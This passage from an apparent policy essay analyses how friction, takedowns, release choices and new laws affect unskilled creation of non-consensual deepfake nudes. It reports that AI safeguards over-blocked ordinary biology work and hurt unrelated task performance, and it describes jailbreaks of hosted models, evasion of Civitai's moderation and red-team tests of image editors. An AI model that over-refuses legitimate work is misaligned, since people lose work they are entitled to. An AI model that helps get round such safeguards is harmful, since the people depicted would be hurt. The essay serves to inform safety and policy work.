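The researchers used a method called synthetic control, because a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead if a whole site was growing anyway. For each deepfake section, they made a weighted mix of the same site's sections for other kinds of pornography, choosing the weights so that activity in the mix closely matched activity in the deepfake section before 28 April. They used the mix's later activity to estimate what would have happened in the deepfake section without the law and the closure. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as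 if the events had affected that one, to see how often a similar gap between a section and its mix appeared by chance.

| Section | Posts per week over the whole study | Average weekly gap in posts after 28 April | Average weekly gap in newly active contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | About 10,000 | +3,294 | Unknown, because posters are anonymous |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | About 1,500 | +737 | +111 |
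| Website B, "AI-generated" | About 900 | +103 | +11 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | About 200 | +17, easily due to chance | No reliable estimate |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | About 500 | −65, possibly due to chance | No reliable estimate |

Activity rose on all three sites, though not in every section. The 4chan result is statistically the weakest. The board had only nine usable comparison sections, so its gap would rank first out of ten by chance one time in ten. The board is still a reasonable place to look for demand, because 86% of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers read were requests for sexual fakes.

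People moving from MrDeepFakes probably can't explain most of the increase. That site's members had posted fewer than 200 items a week on average, while Website A alone gained more than 700. AI tools were also improving and becoming more popular, which could have increased deepfake posts without affecting the other pornography in the comparison. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say they can't fully rule out other influences.

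The timing also makes the results hard to interpret. Activity on Website A began to pull away in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote and close to a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and was still recovering when the House voted. The law and the closure came so close together that the study cannot separate their effects. The study also counts posts and contributors, not viewers or total harm, and nobody knows how many people in MrDeepFakes' huge audience stopped watching.

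Even so, a strong deterrent should have produced a lasting fall somewhere, and the researchers found none. They also saw no sign that the three sites were taking images down. Website A did not appear to honour removal requests, and 4chan's threads disappear within days, probably before a request could take effect. Website B seemed more cooperative. It listed over 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it had agreed not to host.

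Posts on 4chan suggest that the law had so little effect partly because users knew about it but did not expect it to affect them. In October 2025, one user asked whether it had led to any arrests, and another replied that it had not and that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day. Medeiros and colleagues, who collected the exchange, point out that the law covers people who publish images and the platforms that host them, but not people who request images, teach others or build the tools. Some users moved their more extreme images to groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, because they thought the law didn't apply there.

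### The 48-hour rule

The Act's criminal ban took effect when the president signed the law on 19 May 2025, but platforms that host users' content had until 19 May 2026 to give victims a way to request an image's removal, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*. Platforms must now remove the image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request.

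The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. On the first day, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or have no process for making them. The next day, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. It did not name the companies, and its template letter says the warning is not a formal finding of a violation. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

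In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims what to do if a platform had not acted after 48 hours. The agency's warnings and complaint forms show that it is paying attention, but little public evidence yet shows how often platforms comply or whether fewer people now make these images.

The rule will probably help victims more than it deters offenders. Removing an image limits how far it spreads, which matters a great deal to the person in it. But a teenager who loses one fake can, in a minute, make another that isn't an identical copy. Two days is also long enough for a whole school to see an image.

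### Civitai removes real people

In May 2025, Civitai removed models that depicted real people, but many copies remained elsewhere. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that archives Civitai's models and content to evade its moderation. Users on 4chan shared adapters through file-sharing services and torrents, which let people download files from one another instead of from a central site. The ban also did not affect adapters that people had already saved.

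Mentions of adapters, models and other resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, which Medeiros and colleagues interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so the summer figures can't be compared with earlier ones. Mentions may also rise because people can't find the adapters they want. In July, one user complained that the ban had forced the community to make new private adapters, and that they couldn't find any for two of the celebrities they wanted.

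That complaint is evidence that the ban made things harder even for someone who knew where to ask. A casual user who used to type a celebrity's name into Civitai's search box would now have to learn about an archive or a 4chan thread. Many of these users may have given up, but nobody has measured how many.

In October 2025, the nudification app that users mentioned most in the Reddit communities changed its terms so that it could end its rewards programme and delete users' credits. The company apparently did not intend to reduce promotion of its app, but mentions fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about missing credits. The rewards had evidently motivated the promoters, although fewer advertisements do not necessarily mean fewer fake nudes. When a different app disappeared from Telegram, a user asked on Reddit what had happened, and someone answered with a referral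 link to an alternative.

### What happened when police closed booters

Researchers have much better measurements of an older business, the "booter" websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a target with internet traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need hardly any technical skill. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of teenagers who disrupt online exams at school and players who knock opponents off a game. Police believe most customers are minors. Few seem to take precautions, since only about 2% of visits to seized booter sites came through a known public proxy. These customers closely resemble the proposal's baseline user, except in the kind of harm they cause.

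Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured attacks with decoy servers that attackers tried to use to amplify their traffic. They used the long-term trend and the season to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, then looked for periods when the actual number was well below that.

| Event | Estimated fall in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
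| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter at the time (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Courts sentence the creators of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices (autumn 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter web addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

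Multiplying the size of each fall in attacks by its length gives a rough estimate of how many attacks each intervention prevented. The HackForums closure prevented about four weeks' worth of normal worldwide attacks, the FBI operation about three weeks' worth, and the Webstresser closure less than one week's worth. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled after Webstresser closed, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

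Collier and colleagues are cautious about the Mirai figure because other events may have disrupted the market at the same time. They found no consistent effect from publicised court cases. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019) studied the FBI operation using traffic from internet providers and an internet exchange. They also found only a temporary reduction, and saw one booter quickly return at a new address.

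Booters (DDoS-for-hire services) advertised in a section of HackForums, where customers compared them. Closing that section made all booters harder to find, whereas closing Webstresser, a single booter, left customers free to pick another.

#### Adverts and payments

The cheapest measure was an advertising campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. British attacks began growing again within a few months of the campaign's end. Vu and colleagues put the cost at only a few thousand pounds, but report that similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

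Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked mainly by keeping new people from using booters. Many users believed that the attacks were harmless and effectively legal, and a warning could correct that belief before someone bought a first attack. A warning would have been less useful against the 4chan posters who already knew about the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Making payment less convenient may also have deterred many customers. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin to keep using the service, according to an analysis that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the other 89% may have found a different booter, and vDOS probably stayed profitable.

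#### The second wave

In December 2022, the FBI seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-three of the seized booters never came back, and the other 25 returned after a median of 19 hours. Vu and colleagues found that the new sites attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, even though most had nearly identical names.

Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40% after the takedowns but recovered within about six weeks. The police may have caused only part of the drop, since attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. The revived sites had not regained their visitors, so most of the recovery must have come from other booters, many of them small and new.

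A second round of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect on the number of attacks. It hit 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the first round. All 11 returned, typically within two days. The first round had driven out the less committed operators, and those who remained were better prepared. Some kept spare addresses ready and announced them to customers on Telegram.

A recovery in attacks doesn't prove that the same customers returned. Suppose a booter has 1,000 teenage customers, a seizure persuades 600 of them to stop for good, and 600 new ones arrive the next term. The number of attacks would recover completely, even though most of the original customers had quit. Friction can therefore deter individuals without lastingly reducing the number of attacks, unless it also keeps newcomers out.

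### When friction deters and when it displaces

Friction seems most likely to deter people when every alternative is noticeably harder to find or use, and when they may lose their reason for wanting the tool before they find one. Someone who wants to win tonight's game probably won't spend a week looking for a booter. A man with a long-standing interest in fake pictures of a celebrity can wait for somebody to upload a new adapter. This may partly explain why the booter operations produced clear falls and the events of spring 2025 did not, although the studies also measured different things.

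Users are more likely to move to another service after a ban or takedown when an equally easy one exists and somebody has a reason to point them to it. Booter operators told their customers where to go, and nudification apps pay their users to recruit others. Sometimes the same company supplies the substitute. When X restricted Grok's public image editing, Grok's separate app still generated sexual images in private. Closing one site among many usually leaves an easy substitute, so measures that cover many services at once work better.

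The measure also has to continue for as long as new people keep arriving. The British adverts worked for roughly as long as they ran, and a developer who blocks one nudification prompt and then stops looking for others should expect a similarly temporary effect.

The effect of displacement also depends on where people go. Suppose 1,000 people each make one fake a month with a free app, and the app closes. If 900 stop and 100 move to a paid app where they make two each, the total falls from 1,000 fakes a month to 200. If those 100 instead join a forum, learn to train their own models and make 15 each, the total rises to 1,500. In both cases the closure deterred 90% of the users. None of these studies followed individual deepfake users from one site to the next, so they don't show which outcome is more common.

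## How would release decisions change?

A release decision helps determine which tools people get, while a takedown comes after they have started using one. In 2022, two companies released similar image generators four months apart and handled them very differently. This unplanned comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on how release choices affect unskilled misuse.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and kept the model on its own servers. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checked finished images, made users register with an email address and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got DALL-E 2 to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make such images of particular people on a large scale.

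Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1 in August with open weights. It had trained the model on loosely filtered images from the web, including pornography and some child sexual abuse material. The model came with a filter for sexual images, but anyone who downloaded it could turn the filter off by editing the code. Versions that other people built from Stable Diffusion 1 became the main tools for making AI-generated non-consensual intimate images (NCII).

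The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of open weights, because the two companies also used different training data and filters. Misuse of DALL-E 2 would also have been harder to see, since users of a hosted model don't share adapters that researchers can count. Hosting lets a developer enforce safeguards, but the Grok episode showed that it doesn't protect people unless the developer builds them.

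### Filtering the training data

Stability AI's next two releases allow a narrower comparison, because all three models came from one company and had open weights. For version 2, released in November 2022, the company filtered adult images out of the training data. Users complained, and the company appears to have dropped the filter for SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that users had built from each version and tagged as adult. The last column is derived from their ratios of adult models to other models.

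| Version | Adult images filtered from training data? | Models tagged as adult | Adult models per 100 others | Other models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | No | 37,075 | 49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Yes | 186 | 20 | 900 |
| SDXL | Apparently not | 19,015 | 69 | 28,000 |

Users built about 200 times as many adult models from version 1 as from version 2, but they also built about 80 times as many models of other kinds. Most of the difference therefore comes from people hardly using version 2. Adult models made up about one in six of those built from version 2, compared with one in three for version 1.

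The filter may have caused some of this general neglect. One Reddit user wrote that version 2 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Others complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design and in users' preferences may also have contributed. The unpopularity hurt Stability AI. A developer who filters training data may lose users who never wanted to harm anyone, because much adult content doesn't depict real people.

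These counts also don't measure how many fakes the filter prevented, because anyone who wanted to make one could keep using version 1, which Stability AI could not recall. This may help explain why filtering seemed to work for version 2 but not for Wan, an open-weight video model whose developers also reported filtering. Few people had a reason to retrain version 2 on sexual images when version 1 could already make them, but they had a reason to retrain Wan if it was better at video than any unfiltered model.

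### Three questions about a release

An assessor who started with the least skilled user would ask three questions about a planned release:

1. What can this person do on the first day with the interface alone?
2. What could they do once other people have built ready-made tools?
3. What would the developer be unable to undo?

For a feature that lets users upload a photograph and describe how to change it, the release decision would depend heavily on whether the developer hosts the feature or publishes the model's weights.

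#### The feature as a hosted service

To find out what the feature allows on the first day, the developer could recruit 20 untrained people and give each a free account and a photograph of an adult who has agreed to the test. The testers would have ten minutes to produce a nude picture. If each has a 15% chance of success, there is a 96% chance that at least one will succeed. If each has only a 1% chance, the test would miss the problem about four times in five, so the developer would need automated tests to find rarer failures.

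The ready-made tools for misusing a hosted feature are mostly jailbreaks, stolen or resold access, and apps that customers build on it. A skilled tester could spend a few days looking for a jailbreak and then give it to the same 20 people. Another could sign up as a business customer, build a simple nudification app and measure how long the developer's monitoring takes to flag it.

If something goes wrong, the developer can switch the feature off or repair it. In the summer of 2026, a jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls. The model returned with a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Nobody could have repaired every copy of an open-weight model this way.

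But a developer can't retrieve pictures that have already spread. That is a good reason to show edited photographs only to the person who asked for them, so that publishing one takes an extra step. This would barely inconvenience honest users.

#### The feature with open weights

Publishing the weights might look safer on the first day. Users would need a suitable computer and would have to install the model and an interface, which our teenager probably wouldn't do. If the developer had filtered the training data, even people who managed to install it might get poor results.

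What the least skilled user can do with a released model can change within weeks. At first, people who misused Stable Diffusion 1 to make sexual images mostly depicted celebrities. In September 2022, a month after the model's release, a technique called DreamBooth let users teach it a new face from three to five pictures. Others added simple interfaces, and soon anyone with a few photographs online could be a target.

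To answer the second question, the developer would have to do this work itself before release. It would remove the filters, retrain the model on sexual images whose subjects had agreed to this use, connect it to a simple interface and give the result to the 20 testers. If two succeeded with the original model and 18 with the retrained one, the developer should base its release decision on the 18.

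Third, the developer could undo almost nothing after releasing the weights. Suppose a flaw in the hosted feature lets people make 10,000 fakes a day, and the developer fixes it after nine days, when they have made 90,000. If the same flaw in an open-weight model lets people make only 1,000 a day, they reach that total after 90 days and pass a million within three years.

A developer might reasonably launch the hosted feature after fixing the problems the testers found, but keep the weights private. It could also offer the feature to a small group first, or let customers retrain the model on the developer's servers, where it could see what they were trying to make. Kamachee and colleagues recommend steps like these before a full open-weight release, but note that small companies and academics would find them harder to afford.

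### From possible misuse to actual misuse

Knowing that a model could make fake nudes is different from knowing that people will use it to make them. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the investigation into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. The last column applies each stage to the image-editing feature.

| Stage | Question | A test of the image-editing feature |
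|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Could the system do this at all? | A skilled tester tries to get one convincing nude picture |
| Performance | How well does it do this? | Untrained people try both the feature and an existing nudification app, and the assessor compares the results |
| Observed use | Do people do this in practice? | The developer samples requests, studies complaints and reads forums |

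The performance stage matters more when the assessment starts from the unskilled user. A skilled tester could probably get at least one nude picture from most capable image models, so a plausibility test would hardly distinguish a dangerous release from an ordinary one. The developer would learn much more by measuring how often untrained people succeed and how much better they do than with existing apps.

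A negative result at the plausibility stage is also hard to trust, because the testers might have succeeded with a better prompt or extra training. Goldstein and Sastry suggest adding a safety margin. If a model comes close to doing something harmful, and known improvements could make up the difference, the assessor can treat the misuse as plausible. For an open-weight model, the margin has to cover any improvements hobbyists might make later.

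Observed use is the most direct evidence, but it comes after release, too late to inform a decision about releasing the weights. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people make with it and has to rely on what they share publicly. Even good observations apply only to the product as it was at the time. When Kamachee and colleagues examined discussions of Grok's video generator in November 2025, they found it less disproportionately associated with sexual content than Wan. The surge in sexualised images from Grok's photo editing came a few weeks later.

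### One skilled person can serve everyone

When a developer hosts a model, it can often test separately for misuse by skilled and unskilled attackers. With open weights, the two risks are no longer separate, because an unskilled attacker can download whatever a skilled one has made.

A safeguard creates much less friction when one person can remove it and share the result. Suppose a developer makes its model so resistant to retraining that a skilled hobbyist needs 100 hours to add sexual content. If the hobbyist shares the retrained model and 50,000 people download it, the work averages about seven seconds per person. The safeguard works only if it discourages everyone who could do the retraining and would share the result.

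Researchers are trying to build safeguards that would stop even a capable hobbyist with plenty of spare time. Kamachee and colleagues describe a method that made image models resist up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual content while still being able to learn from harmless pictures. A determined hobbyist could train for longer, and many current methods fail sooner.

#### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

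In 2025, before releasing the weights of its two gpt-oss language models, OpenAI simulated the skilled modifier by retraining gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. For biology, OpenAI rewarded the model for success on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, OpenAI trained it to write and run code in "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

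Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the tests, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

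The argument from strength works well here. If OpenAI's specialists couldn't get the model to the High threshold, novices probably couldn't download a version that dangerous. But the margin was sometimes narrow. Zhang reports that on one test of practical biology knowledge, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model.

The tests covered only biology and hacking. Gpt-oss produces only text, so it can't make fake nudes, but it could write blackmail messages or help plan a harassment campaign. People could also retrain it for those purposes, and testing for this would be much cheaper than the biology test.

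#### The tests that nobody reported

Developers of video models have had more reason to test for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video models and wrote to all ten developers, but only one replied. In the reports and that reply, two developers said they had filtered sexual content from the training data, and two said they had tested whether the model could produce it. None reported testing the model after harmful retraining. Five licences prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but a developer can hardly enforce a licence against someone who runs the model at home.

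OpenAI published a worst-case test for harms that very few people would attempt, but none of these ten developers appears to have published one for a harm that hobbyists were already causing with models like theirs. Some may have run tests without reporting them, or reported them in languages other than English. Hobbyists can do the retraining on ordinary equipment, so cost is a weak reason to leave such a test out.

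#### Models that run at home

Keeping a model on a company's servers may only delay misuse if a smaller open-weight model can soon do the same thing. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 open-weight language models and found that the model size needed to reach one fairly modest benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated that consumer-grade equipment would have enough computing power for nearly all of the disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns considered.

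Puri acknowledges that benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful a model is, and that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out the campaigns. The estimates also measure computing power, not skill. A teenager with a powerful enough laptop may still not know how to run a voice-cloning campaign on it, unless somebody has built an app that does it.

Restricting access to powerful chips wouldn't solve this. The legitimate tasks that Puri examined, such as transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures, needed more computing power than the harmful campaigns did. Any limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the legitimate work.

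### Is the cat already out of the bag?

A developer might argue that if people already have Stable Diffusion and Wan, safeguards on the next model make no difference. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. This claim about marginal risk is right when equally good tools are just as easy to find and use.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that inconvenience matters even when people can still get what they want elsewhere, especially when many offenders are unskilled minors. They cite research which found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%. The pirated copies still existed, but casual users were less likely to find them.

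The comparison is encouraging but not very close. A search engine that removes links affects the easiest route to pirated films for millions of people, but when a single developer withholds a model, every other model is still available. People can also deliberately restore access to what was removed. After Civitai removed models of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

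The argument is weakest when the new product is easier to use or more widely available than the old ones, as Grok's photo editing was. Relying on the argument also allows risks to build up. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that raises an unskilled person's chance of success by two percentage points. Each can truthfully say that its release changed little, but together they have raised the chance by 20 points. A developer could guard against this by comparing its model with those available a year or two earlier as well as with the latest ones.

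Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model in ways a hosted one doesn't allow, and Zhang notes that open release spreads power beyond a few companies. Some adults also want to make sexual images of themselves or of consenting partners, which takes nearly the same capability an abuser needs. These benefits are a reason to decide model by model. A developer could publish the weights of a language model that passed its tests and withhold those of an image editor that failed.

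### One model with two levels of access

Hosting lets a developer give different people different versions of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two products that share the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

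This arrangement suits the unskilled baseline well in one respect, because the developer doesn't have to choose one level of strictness for both an unskilled teenager and a hospital's security team. Anonymous new users get the strict version by default. Organisations, which have the resources to handle the paperwork, must prove a good purpose to get a less strict one.

The public still loses some legitimate use. When Anthropic introduced the first pair of models in June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even at a low trigger rate, most interruptions can be false alarms. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the safeguards interrupted 500, at least 499 of the interruptions would be false alarms.

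*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, though the model still refuses riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests the original settings had blocked a lot of ordinary biology. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, because hacking safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

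Anthropic softened these interruptions by passing blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the user usually still got an answer. This fallback makes sense for harms that require a very capable model, but it wouldn't work for fake nudes, because a weaker image model could make them too. The public version of the image-editing feature would have to refuse these requests altogether.

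#### Should everyone prove who they are?

A developer could extend the same idea by checking the identity of anyone who wants to edit photographs of people. This might deter someone acting on a passing grudge, because the company would know their name. But if one user in 1,000 would misuse the feature, the company would collect identity details from 999 innocent people for every offender. If those records leaked, harassers could search them for home addresses. The check would also exclude people without suitable documents, and a teenager might get past it by using a parent's account.

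A check on the user also doesn't show whether the person in the photograph consented. Asking that person would address the harm more directly, but the company would then hold personal information about them as well. An ordinary photo editor could refuse to undress real people at all, which would require far less personal data than either check. Identity checks make more sense for exceptions, such as a medical service that needs to produce realistic images of bodies.

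### What the law now requires

European law has moved towards the unskilled baseline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

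The ban covers apps designed for nudification and can also cover a general-purpose image editor. According to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the law if its system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". This test is close to asking what someone can do on their first day with only the interface. A developer that had planned only for misuse by experts and states could easily fail it.

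The wording is less clear about what happens once others have built tools. Training an adapter on a particular person is arguably a significant technical modification, but loading one that someone else trained takes a few clicks. The European Union says that providers must take reasonable corrective measures when people get around the safeguards, and that what is reasonable depends partly on how the system was released, including whether it was open source. Regulators or courts will have to decide how much that requires of a developer who can't change the copies people already have.

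The ban also doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok made would probably be legal under it. This exclusion protects harmless products such as apps for trying on clothes, but a developer who tested only for compliance could still release a feature that humiliates people.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000, so large developers risk far larger fines than the small operators who specialise in these apps. Enforcement may also be uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria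 and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

British law deals with toolmakers and users separately. Since 29 June, it has been an offence under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* to make, adapt or supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The offence applies if a reasonable person would consider that the thing was for this use, but defendants are not guilty if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. The Act covers programs, services and "information in electronic form", which probably includes adapters and might include some guides. It could therefore apply to the hobbyists on whom unskilled users depend. In October, the Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

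The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* covers the users. According to SWGfL, a British online safety charity, it has been illegal in England and Wales since 6 February 2026 to intentionally create a fake intimate image of another person without their consent, or to ask someone else to. In England, the teenager would break the law by making the picture, even if nobody else saw it. Someone who posted a request on 4chan would also break the law, but the police would have to identify them to enforce it.
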